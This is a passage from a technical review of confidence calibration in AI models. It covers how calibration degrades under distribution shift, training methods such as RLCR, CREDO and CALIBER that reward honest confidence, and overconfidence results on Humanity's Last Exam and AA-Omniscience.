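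Steadiness can be a bad sign, however. Xia and colleagues also found that most measures barely changed when the meaning of the answer changed. Standard scores can miss this problem. In a simulation, a measure that depended on how hard each question was but ignored the answer had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it would give a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question identical confidence. Such a measure would survive any rewording, but it would fail if the model began to make different mistakes on questions of the same apparent difficulty.

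### Do size and broad pretraining soften the decline?

Larger and newer image models seem to lose less calibration when the inputs change. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration error generally rose with the strength of the shift, but rose less in larger models. Among language models, however, the gap in AUROC between English and African languages was wider at 32 billion parameters than at 7 or 8 billion in both families that Grimbly tested at several sizes. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested to the largest, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English, for which the models already had plenty of text, but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages.

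Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent image models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet, 95 corrupted versions of it, and two sets of new photographs. On the original ImageNet images, the recent models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. As the images got worse, the older models' ECE rose as usual, but the recent models' ECE fell. On new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

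Shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in every model, though less in the recent ones. The recent models were already underconfident, so this brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, even though their confidence fell less than it should have. For example, a model might be right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%. If corruption cuts its accuracy to 68% and its confidence to 66%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, but confidence has fallen by only 11 points while accuracy has fallen by 18.

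The same arithmetic explains why correcting these models can worsen their calibration when the inputs change. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016 by raising its confidence, but this also removed the underconfidence that would have offset a drop in accuracy. At the two heaviest levels of corruption, the correction raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. Label smoothing had involved a similar trade-off in RoBERTa, worsening calibration on familiar data and improving it elsewhere.

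Hekler and colleagues mainly credit pretraining on vast amounts of similar images. They base this on a further test, in which they fine-tuned the models on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. Calibration got worse along with accuracy for every model, including the recent ones. But the older vision transformer had also been pretrained on a broad image collection of about the same size, and its calibration still declined as usual on ImageNet. Training methods that discourage high confidence may therefore matter as much as the data. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the two.

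The ranking of models also changed on medical images. Across four datasets, including X-rays and ultrasound, convolutional networks (which build up an image from small patches) were more accurate and better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. Good results on everyday photographs therefore did not reliably indicate which model to trust in a clinic.

Models built for a specialist field can also be poorly calibrated when inputs shift within that field. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models pretrained on satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one had an ECE of 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with a temperature fitted on clear images. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to report better confidence, a more ambitious fix than temperature scaling, but it also found that calibration on unfamiliar tasks remains difficult.

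### If the training data cover nearly everything

One could object that this evidence comes mostly from models trained on fairly limited data. The training data of a language model trained on most of the public internet includes medicine, law, Marathi and typing errors, so few inputs are new to it. Nakkiran and colleagues use a version of this argument to explain why they expect base models to be calibrated on ordinary question sets.

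The objection has some force. It is consistent with the small effect of translation on GPT-5.4, and with GPT-4's nearly calibrated answers to medical licensing questions. A specialist subject may not be a shift for a model trained on its textbooks. But according to the theory of multicalibration, broad data can protect against a new mixture of familiar inputs only if the model learned to tell them apart and had enough of each. Rare languages fail the last condition. A correction fitted to a narrow set of questions after pretraining also lacks the breadth of the original data.

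Training on more text does not remove other shifts, because the input looks familiar but the outcome has changed. The simplest example is the passage of time. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of its answers about who holds 1,000 public offices, and about 900 are correct when its training data end. If a tenth of the offices change hands each year, roughly 810 of its answers to the same questions will be correct a year later, and 730 a year after that. A model that has access to the date and allows for turnover could lower its confidence to match, but one that answers as if no time had passed becomes more overconfident every year.

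The standard for a right answer can change as well. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, used sentence pairs for which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Developers usually fit a temperature to a single label per example, which hides disagreement. When Dogah scored the models against the full spread of human judgements, the best temperature was 2 to 3.5 times as high as the one fitted to single labels. The models were small, with at most 340 million parameters, but a model of any size can't learn from more training text whether its user wants the chance that an answer matches the official label or the share of people who would agree with it.

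Selection may be the most important of these shifts in practice. People tend to bring an AI system the questions they couldn't settle themselves, and benchmark designers often keep the questions that earlier models got wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, and 80 are right. If selection removes three quarters of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, 20 right and 20 wrong answers remain, so answers given with 80% confidence are now right only 50% of the time. This is the screening example again, with "the answer is right" in place of "the patient has the disease". The model may have seen the subjects of all these questions in training, and the wording of the questions may not show how they were chosen. Correcting the confidence requires knowing the new rate of right answers, which someone can learn only by checking a sample of the answers.

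## Can training restore calibration, and does the repair carry over to new tasks?

Most tests give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues, in the paper that relates calibration to log loss, argue that this scoring rewards guessing. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. A developer who picks the model version with the highest test score will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

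They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns zero. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6.

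This removes the incentive to guess, but the model only has to sort answers into those above and below the threshold. With a 75% threshold, it could get the best possible score without distinguishing an answer that is 80% likely to be correct from one that is 99% likely.

### A reward for honest confidence

In 2025 Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced a reward that covers the whole range of confidence, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They named the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence $q$. It earns one point if the answer is right, minus the squared error of the confidence. A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

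$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the model states confidence $p$, and it then equals $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, giving A with 60% confidence has an expected reward of 0.36. The expected reward falls to 0.24 for A with 95% confidence and to 0.16 for B with 40% confidence.

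RLCR is closely related to the threshold penalty. Multiplying the threshold scores by $1-t$ gives a right answer $1-t$ and a wrong one $-t$, without changing when the model should answer. If the threshold is then drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence $q$ is higher, a right answer scores $q - q^2/2$ on average and a wrong one $-q^2/2$. Both are exactly half the RLCR reward, so RLCR in effect trains a model for users with every possible threshold.

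The squared error can't be swapped for just any proper scoring rule. Puri and colleagues note that the proof for RLCR covers only a particular class of them. The logarithmic score shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model earns one point for a right answer, plus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With honest confidence, its expected reward is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

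The expected reward is −0.07 for an answer that is 60% likely to be right, and 0 for an answer that is sure to be wrong and is given with 0% confidence. The model would therefore get a higher reward for writing nonsense with 0% confidence than for giving any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for right answers lowers that threshold but never removes the problem, because the logarithmic penalty rises so steeply near zero that some unlikely answers always score lower than nonsense.

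Even a squared-error penalty fails if its weight is too large. With double weight, a model that reports its true probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and 1/2. RLCR uses a weight of 1, the largest that avoids negative expected rewards.

### Changing how the model reports confidence

RLCR's incentives are right, but a model can still be slow to learn from them. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to the model writing its confidence as text. If it writes 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability after the same response, its expected squared error is 0.04 higher than if it always wrote the average, 0.7. That difference is the variance of the written number. Their method, CREDO, adds two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the total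 for both, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts this value directly rather than through a reward on a sampled number.

Wang and colleagues, who had found that reasoning models rarely state a confidence below 0.5, worked on the confidences a model states before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model writes, and they prove that the push towards a number is proportional to how often the model already writes it. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.5 in the rest. By their formula, the push towards 0.5 is about 25 times weaker than if the model wrote both numbers equally often.

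Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the response is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right 60% of the time, a right response gets 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. They then train on equal numbers of responses at each target so that training covers the whole range. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones.

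In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) ask the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is right, training penalises a gap between the two confidence scores. When the answer is wrong, training penalises high confidence in the reasoning, in addition to the usual RLCR penalty.

All three studies trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths, which makes their results fairly easy to compare. Fan and colleagues tested theirs on programming, Wang and colleagues mostly on trivia and reading comprehension, and Lee and Lee on multi-step reasoning and factual questions. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

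| New tasks | Training | Maths | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | RLVR | 71%, 0.199 | 50%, 0.315 |
| Programming | RLCR | 68%, 0.159 | 50%, 0.228 |
| Programming | CREDO | 75%, 0.103 | 50%, 0.138 |
| Trivia and reading | RLVR | 64%, 0.315 | 44%, 0.515 |
| Trivia and reading | RLCR | 65%, 0.145 | 44%, 0.312 |
| Trivia and reading | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67%, 0.086 | 46%, 0.182 |
| Reasoning and facts | RLVR | 67%, 0.32 | 47%, 0.48 |
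| Reasoning and facts | RLCR | 66%, 0.16 | 51%, 0.22 |
| Reasoning and facts | RL-ARC | 66%, 0.15 | 52%, 0.17 |

The repair carries over to new tasks, where RLCR's ECE was 28% to 54% lower than RLVR's and the newer methods' ECEs were 56% to 65% lower than RLVR's. But every ECE in the table is higher on the new tasks than on maths, and RLCR's more than doubled on trivia and reading.

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, calibration also carried over better from programming to maths than from maths to programming. CREDO's ECE on maths was 0.117 after training on programming, only slightly worse than the 0.103 it reached after training on maths. Its ECE on programming was 0.138 after training on maths, compared with 0.064 after training on programming.

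Calibration training sometimes lowers accuracy. Lee and Lee found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 59% of maths questions right after RLVR but 52% after RLCR. RL-ARC recovered more than half the difference.

### Lower confidence without better judgement

A model can lower its ECE on unfamiliar questions just by becoming less confident about all of them. Lee and Lee's results for an older model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, look much like this. On the new tasks, its ECE was 0.50 after RLVR, 0.20 after RLCR and 0.16 after RL-ARC, but its AUROC was only 0.54 after either kind of calibration training. Its Brier score after RL-ARC was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a model gets by giving every answer 50% confidence. Calibration training did more to help Qwen3 distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC on the new tasks was 0.55 after RLVR, 0.66 after RLCR and 0.69 after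 RL-ARC.

Training a separate estimator to judge the model's answers, without changing the model, worked well on maths but transferred poorly. For Qwen3, Lee and Lee's estimator had an AUROC of 0.83 on maths, as good as RL-ARC's, but only 0.57 on the new tasks. Its ECE rose only from 0.20 to 0.24, so anyone looking at ECE alone would have missed most of the failure.

### Asking before and after the reasoning

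*CALIBER* has the model state its confidence before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so the right target is its success rate over many attempts. If 6 out of 10 attempts succeed, the target for all ten is 0.6. After reasoning, the model also has a solution, so the target is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training adds a squared-error reward for each stated confidence to the usual reward for a correct answer.

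The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on maths problems with numerical answers, then tested them on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They trained models with RLCR and several other methods in the same setup. The table uses the confidence the models stated after their reasoning.

| Model and test | Accuracy, CALIBER | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
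| 7 billion, maths | 78% | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
| 7 billion, GPQA | 38% | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 |
| 7 billion, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 |
| 7 billion, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 |
| 30 billion, maths | 82% | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 30 billion, GPQA | 58% | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| 30 billion, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| 30 billion, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

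The transfer results are more trustworthy than the maths results. The researchers chose which saved version of each model to report by its scores on the same maths questions that appear in the table, which makes every method look better on those questions. They made no further selection for the other three tests. Accuracy after CALIBER was within about two points of accuracy after RLVR on every test. The larger model did much worse after RLCR on GPQA, getting 43% right compared with 60% after RLVR.

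The repair falls well short on SimpleQA. Both models got about 5% of the questions right. If they were overconfident throughout, the ECEs imply average confidences of about 35% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger. A model that gave every answer 5% confidence would have had a better Brier score, 0.05, than CALIBER's 0.163 and 0.214. For the larger model, a rival method's ECE of 0.374 was slightly lower than CALIBER's, but the method was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

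A good calibration score on familiar questions can be misleading. One method had the model state its confidence only before reasoning. For the larger model on maths, its ECE was 0.023, almost the same as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508, where 0.5 is chance. On each of the three new tests, its accuracy and ECE add up to about 80%, as they would for a model that states 80% confidence on every question. That confidence is nearly right for the maths problems, 83% of which the model solved, but on SimpleQA the ECE was 0.756.

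To check whether the targets mattered, the researchers swapped them, so that the early figure predicted whether one particular answer would be right and the late one predicted the overall success rate. On maths, the smaller model's ECE was slightly lower with the swap. On the new tests, the original pairing had the lower ECE in all six cases, and the largest proportional difference was for the 30-billion-parameter model on GPQA (0.025 compared with 0.143). The researchers suggest that judging the question first teaches the model to detect general signs of difficulty, but they have not tested this directly.

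The reasoning itself changed the stated confidence only modestly. On the new tests, the smaller model's confidence rose after reasoning by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by an average of 3.6 points when its answer was wrong.

### Calibrating against the model's own agreement

All these methods need questions with known answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) does without them. It samples two responses to each question and records only whether the final answers match. One match is weak evidence about a single question, but matches can be pooled across responses with similar scores on some measure, such as token probability. If 70 of 100 such responses match their partners, responses with that score can get a confidence of 0.7. After calibration, the model has to answer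 each new question only once.

The method, BASC, comes in two versions. One corrects the model's token probabilities. The other first trains a small classifier to predict agreement from the model's internal state, then corrects the classifier's output. Zollo and colleagues tested both on nine reasoning models, first with calibration questions from the same source as the test questions, then with calibration questions from a different source. These shifts in source were between groups of languages, between two sets of maths problems, and among three sets of science and trivia questions. The table gives average ECE.

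| Confidence measure | Same source: maths | Same source: questions | New languages | New maths | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Corrected token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Trained classifier, corrected | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| 100 fresh samples per question | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

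On questions from the same source, correcting token probabilities worked at least as well as training a classifier. It did worse than the classifier under every shift, and on new maths problems it was worse than no correction. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement varies between datasets. The classifier still cut ECE by 44% across languages and 46% across question sets, but by only 6% on new maths problems.

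Fresh samples transferred best because they measure agreement on the new question itself, but they require 100 responses instead of one. Their ECE on new questions was still 0.141, and no method based on agreement can detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Keeping the doubt from early training

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, try to prevent the loss of calibration during fine-tuning instead of repairing it afterwards. In the image classifiers and language models they fine-tuned, calibration was best early on, and further training raised accuracy slightly but made calibration much worse. Their method saves a copy of the model at the best-calibrated point. It then trains with the usual log loss plus two penalties for moving away from the early copy, one based on its predictions and the other on probabilities derived from how it groups similar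 examples. The method worked much less well when the reference was a later copy with higher accuracy.

They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ARC-Easy, a set of simple school science questions, and tested it on three other sets.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, new method | ECE, ordinary | ECE, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 93% | 93% | 0.065 | 0.017 |
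| SciQ | 92% | 92% | 0.067 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80% | 78% | 0.183 | 0.093 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72% | 73% | 0.254 | 0.125 |

The method cut ECE by about half or more on every set, but on the two harder ones the remaining ECE was still five to seven times as large as on ARC-Easy. The difficulty of ARC-Challenge doesn't fully explain this, because ECE on it was 0.036 when Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge itself.

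### Compared with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling takes far less compute than any of this retraining, but a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that a single number may be too crude a correction, that the fixed model may have no temperature that suits every task, or that the fit may pick up quirks of the calibration questions.

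Jin and colleagues' alternative, CALM, fine-tunes the model together with a separate temperature for each token, and encourages more spread-out probabilities on held-out questions. They report particular advantages on unfamiliar data. Spreading out probabilities requires no answer key, but it also provides no way to tell when confidence has fallen far enough. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that confidence could fall too far, so they require the model to keep the ordinary training loss as low as possible.

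The main comparisons for CREDO, CalibSFT, RL-ARC and CALIBER leave out temperature scaling, but the CALIBER results allow a rough estimate of how well it would have worked. After RLVR, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy and ECE add up to at least 99% on every test, so it was almost always certain of its answers. A temperature fitted on maths would lower this nearly constant confidence to about 83%, the model's accuracy on maths. Its ECE would then be about 0.23 on GPQA, 0.26 on TriviaQA and 0.78 on SimpleQA. RLCR's ECEs on these tests were 0.130, 0.144 and 0.437, and CALIBER's were lower still. For this model, at least, retraining improved calibration on unfamiliar questions more than a single temperature would have.

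Correcting a language model's confidence without retraining it becomes much more attractive when someone can check answers from the new task. As a benchmark, Zollo and colleagues fitted their classifier and correction to 400 questions from the same source as the test, using the known answers instead of agreement. The average ECE was 0.051, lower than with any of their methods that had no answer key.

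## How well calibrated are the strongest models on very hard questions?

Even after calibration training, the models in the CALIBER study were badly overconfident on SimpleQA, which was very hard for them. Far stronger models have been tested on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is very hard for them too. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI launched the exam in 2025. It has 2,500 questions, mostly from professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, and about three quarters of them require a short written answer. The center treats overconfidence on the exam as a safety problem and uses it as one of six tests of high-risk behaviour in its Risk Index, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

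Each model gives an answer and states its confidence. The exam's calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE.

When *Humanity's Last Exam* launched, models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80. The table shows selected later results from Scale AI's August 2025 leaderboard for the exam and the current Scale Labs leaderboard. The model names come from Wikipedia's article on the exam, which copies some of the scores. The last column gives the calibration error of a hypothetical model with the same accuracy that is always certain.

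| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place, August 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Third place, August 2025 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| First place, current | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second place, current | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |

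Between August 2025 and the current leaderboard, the leader's accuracy more than doubled and its calibration error fell from 50 to 39. But the error of an always-certain model with the same accuracy would have fallen further, from 75 to 45, so the leader's error rose from 67% to 86% of that figure. The leader's error therefore fell because more of its answers were right, as in many of the earlier comparisons between small and large models, and the drop is not evidence of better self-judgement.

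The rest of the current leaderboard is similar. Scale Labs give calibration errors for 11 of the 13 models with accuracies above 30%. These errors range from 20 to 57, compared with 69 to 89 for the 22 models with accuracies below 10%. As a share of the error each model would have if it were always certain, the average is 76% for the stronger group and 85% for the weaker one, a much smaller gap than in the raw errors. A good part of the remaining gap is due to the second-placed model, whose share is 37%.

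Newer versions of a model aren't clearly better at judging their own answers either. The February 2026 version of Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists GPT-5 Pro with 31.6% accuracy and an error of 49. GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy was 13 points higher and its error 11 points lower, but as a share of the error a model would have if it were always certain, its error was only slightly lower, at 68% compared with 72%. Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% accuracy and an error of 46. Opus 4.7 got slightly more questions right but had an error of 47, a difference too small to mean much.

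### How the choice of questions raises the error

The organisers selected the questions by testing them on leading models. A short-answer question reached human reviewers only if several of those models answered it incorrectly, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. Reviewers then chose 2,700 public questions, and later corrections reduced these to 2,500.

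Keeping only the questions a model got wrong makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. If a model answers 100 submitted questions with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the organisers keep only the other 40, on which its accuracy is zero and its calibration error is 60 percentage points. The launch results therefore can't show how overconfident the models would have been on expert questions chosen without looking at their answers.

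The effect is weaker for models that the organisers did not use to select questions. Suppose a newer model is also calibrated at 60% confidence on the 100 submissions. If its mistakes were unrelated to the older model's, it would get 60% of the remaining 40 questions right and its calibration error would be zero. Real models share many mistakes because they train on similar text and find similar things hard, so a newer model's error from selection is probably between zero and the older model's. Selection therefore explains the current leader's error of 39 less fully than it explains the errors above 80 at launch.

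It is an even weaker explanation for differences in calibration between models with the same accuracy. The second-placed model and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered the same questions, and their accuracies differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the margin of error. Yet their calibration errors are 20 and 51. Hard questions therefore don't make overconfidence this severe unavoidable. A similar gap existed in August 2025, when a model with 21.6% accuracy had a calibration error of 72 and one with 20.3% had an error of 34.

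Mistakes in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because some correct answers are marked wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and Wikipedia reports that the exam's creators partially replicated the finding. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam, so errors at that rate would affect roughly 5% of all questions. This would not explain most of the calibration errors in the table, unless other subjects have many faulty answers too.

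The Center for AI Safety has been correcting questions in a separate version called HLE-Rolling. In September 2026 it also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so calibration errors on that version won't be directly comparable with earlier results.

### Overconfident on hard tests, underconfident on easy ones

People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models show it too. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. They gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, five of them marketed as reasoning models, and asked the models to state their confidence as a number.

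On average, the models stated 88% confidence in the answers they favoured and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%, and when judging prepared answers, about half of which were false. All the models except the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were underconfident on school science questions and English questions from a college entrance exam.

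These question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues developed LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and the model predicts the age at which the person will die. The model also gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age. The questions range from easy, such as predicting within 20 years for a man who has reached 80, to very hard, such as predicting within one year given only a person's sex.

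The researchers did not need to wait for anyone to die, because official US life tables give the true probabilities. Let $q_i$ be the chance that a person who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, and $S_i$ the chance that the person in the question reaches age $i$. If a model guesses age $k$ with a margin of $r$ years, the probability that it is right is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i.$$

A model's score is therefore a probability and doesn't depend on luck with individual cases. Difficulty also comes from the life tables rather than the model's own mistakes, which avoids the selection problem in Humanity's Last Exam.

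On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but their answers had only a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, they stated an average confidence of 80.5%, and their answers had a 92.0% chance of being right. The wider margin raised their confidence by 46 percentage points but their chance of being right by 82.

Michael and colleagues attribute this to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. Difficulty reduces accuracy directly, but it reduces confidence only as far as the model detects it. If confidence changes too little with difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The accuracy at which overconfidence gives way to underconfidence depends on the test. A straight line through the two LifeEval results puts it at about 66%, but across all the question sets the models were still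 overconfident at 79% accuracy.

Reasoning models did much better than the others, which the researchers call chat models:

| LifeEval average | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Hard-easy slope | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Confidence figures that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

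Accuracy can't explain this difference in calibration, because the two groups guessed about equally well. Both were also close to the 56.8% that the best possible guesses would achieve, so even a far more capable model could hardly guess better and could improve on them mainly by stating its uncertainty more accurately.

The hard-easy slope measures how much overconfidence rises with difficulty, which Michael and colleagues define as one minus the best achievable probability. Suppose a model always states confidence $c$ and makes the best possible guess, with probability $p$ of being right. Its overconfidence is

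$$c - p = (c - 1) + (1 - p),$$

which rises one for one with difficulty, so the slope is 1. If the model lowers its confidence exactly as much as the difficulty warrants, the slope is 0. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, which means that its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. The chat models' average of 0.732 implies that they made only about a quarter of the necessary adjustment. DeepSeek-R1, with a slope of 0.053, made nearly all of it.

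Each LifeEval question states the margin and the person's minimum age, which indicate how hard the question is. A Humanity's Last Exam question about an obscure bone or an ancient inscription may give no such clue, so a model could do well on LifeEval and still be badly overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam. The training data may also have included the life tables, which would have helped the models with both their guesses and their probabilities.

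For the averages on the other question sets, the researchers kept only questions that all 11 models answered in the required format, so that the models were compared on the same questions. This left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged, such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", instead of giving a usable answer. This could make the models look more confident than they were, though there were few such responses. An easier mix of questions would have made the average gap of 9 points smaller.

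### Knowing when not to answer

People who rely on a model may care less about its stated confidence than about whether it declines questions it would get wrong. *AA-Omniscience* measures this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, used an automated agent to write questions from authoritative sources and filter out those that were too easy or ambiguous. It gives the models no search tools and tells them in the prompt that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

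If a model gives $c$ correct answers, $p$ partly correct answers and $i$ incorrect answers, and declines $a$ questions, then

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered incorrectly, out of those it did not get fully right. It can be much higher than the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

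The net score adds one point for a correct answer and deducts one for an incorrect answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Kalai and colleagues propose the same penalty for a 50% threshold, but they would state the threshold in the prompt, and here it is not stated. Two models with the same confidence in each answer could therefore get different scores if one treats the warning about wrong answers as a 90% threshold.

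When Artificial Analysis published the benchmark in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had net scores above zero. The table shows four of the models. The shares of wrong answers, and the net scores for every model except Claude 4.1 Opus, are approximations calculated from the published accuracies and hallucination rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
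| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 48% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | About 0 | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | 26% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 got the same share of questions right, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 10% more of the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku got far fewer questions right than GPT-5 but had a higher net score because it declined to answer much more often.

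General ability predicted these results poorly. MiniMax M2 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS did well on the company's combined index of ten other tests, but hallucinated often enough to have low net scores. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did better than Kimi K2 Thinking, despite being older and scoring lower on that index. Size did not reliably predict the net score either. *AA-Omniscience* reports that the Llama model, which had a hallucination rate of 51%, also outscored larger versions of Kimi K2. A Nemotron model with only 9 billion parameters beat some models of its own size and larger.

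### Why declining often is not calibration

A low hallucination rate can come from caution alone. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models in November 2025. No real model came close to this, and even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions.

A model can also be perfectly calibrated and have the worst possible hallucination rate. Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions, answers them all, and gets 60 right. Its ECE is zero and its net score is 20. But its hallucination rate is 100%, because it answered the other 40 questions wrongly instead of declining to answer any of them.

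Suppose another model declines 80 of the 100 questions and answers the other 20 with 95% confidence, getting 14 right and 6 wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered is 70%, so it is overconfident by 25 points. But its hallucination rate is 6 out of 86, or 7%. The benchmark doesn't collect probabilities, so this model would get the same score as one that stated 70% confidence in the same 20 answers.

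In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its test, which lowered most models' net scores. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting has the best net score, 67, and the best accuracy, 79%. The difference between these figures means that it answers about 12% of all the questions wrongly, compared with 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus a year earlier on the original test.

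But Fable 5.2 is no better at declining to answer when it lacks the knowledge. Of every 100 questions, it doesn't get about 21 fully right, and it gives a wrong answer to about 12 of those, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be between about 51% and 63%. The rate for Claude 4.1 Opus was 48%, but the questions and settings changed between the two tests, so this isn't firm evidence of a decline. Fable 5.2 may also have partial knowledge of the questions it still fails, which would make its wrong answers harder to recognise. Still, the improvement in its net score clearly comes from greater knowledge.

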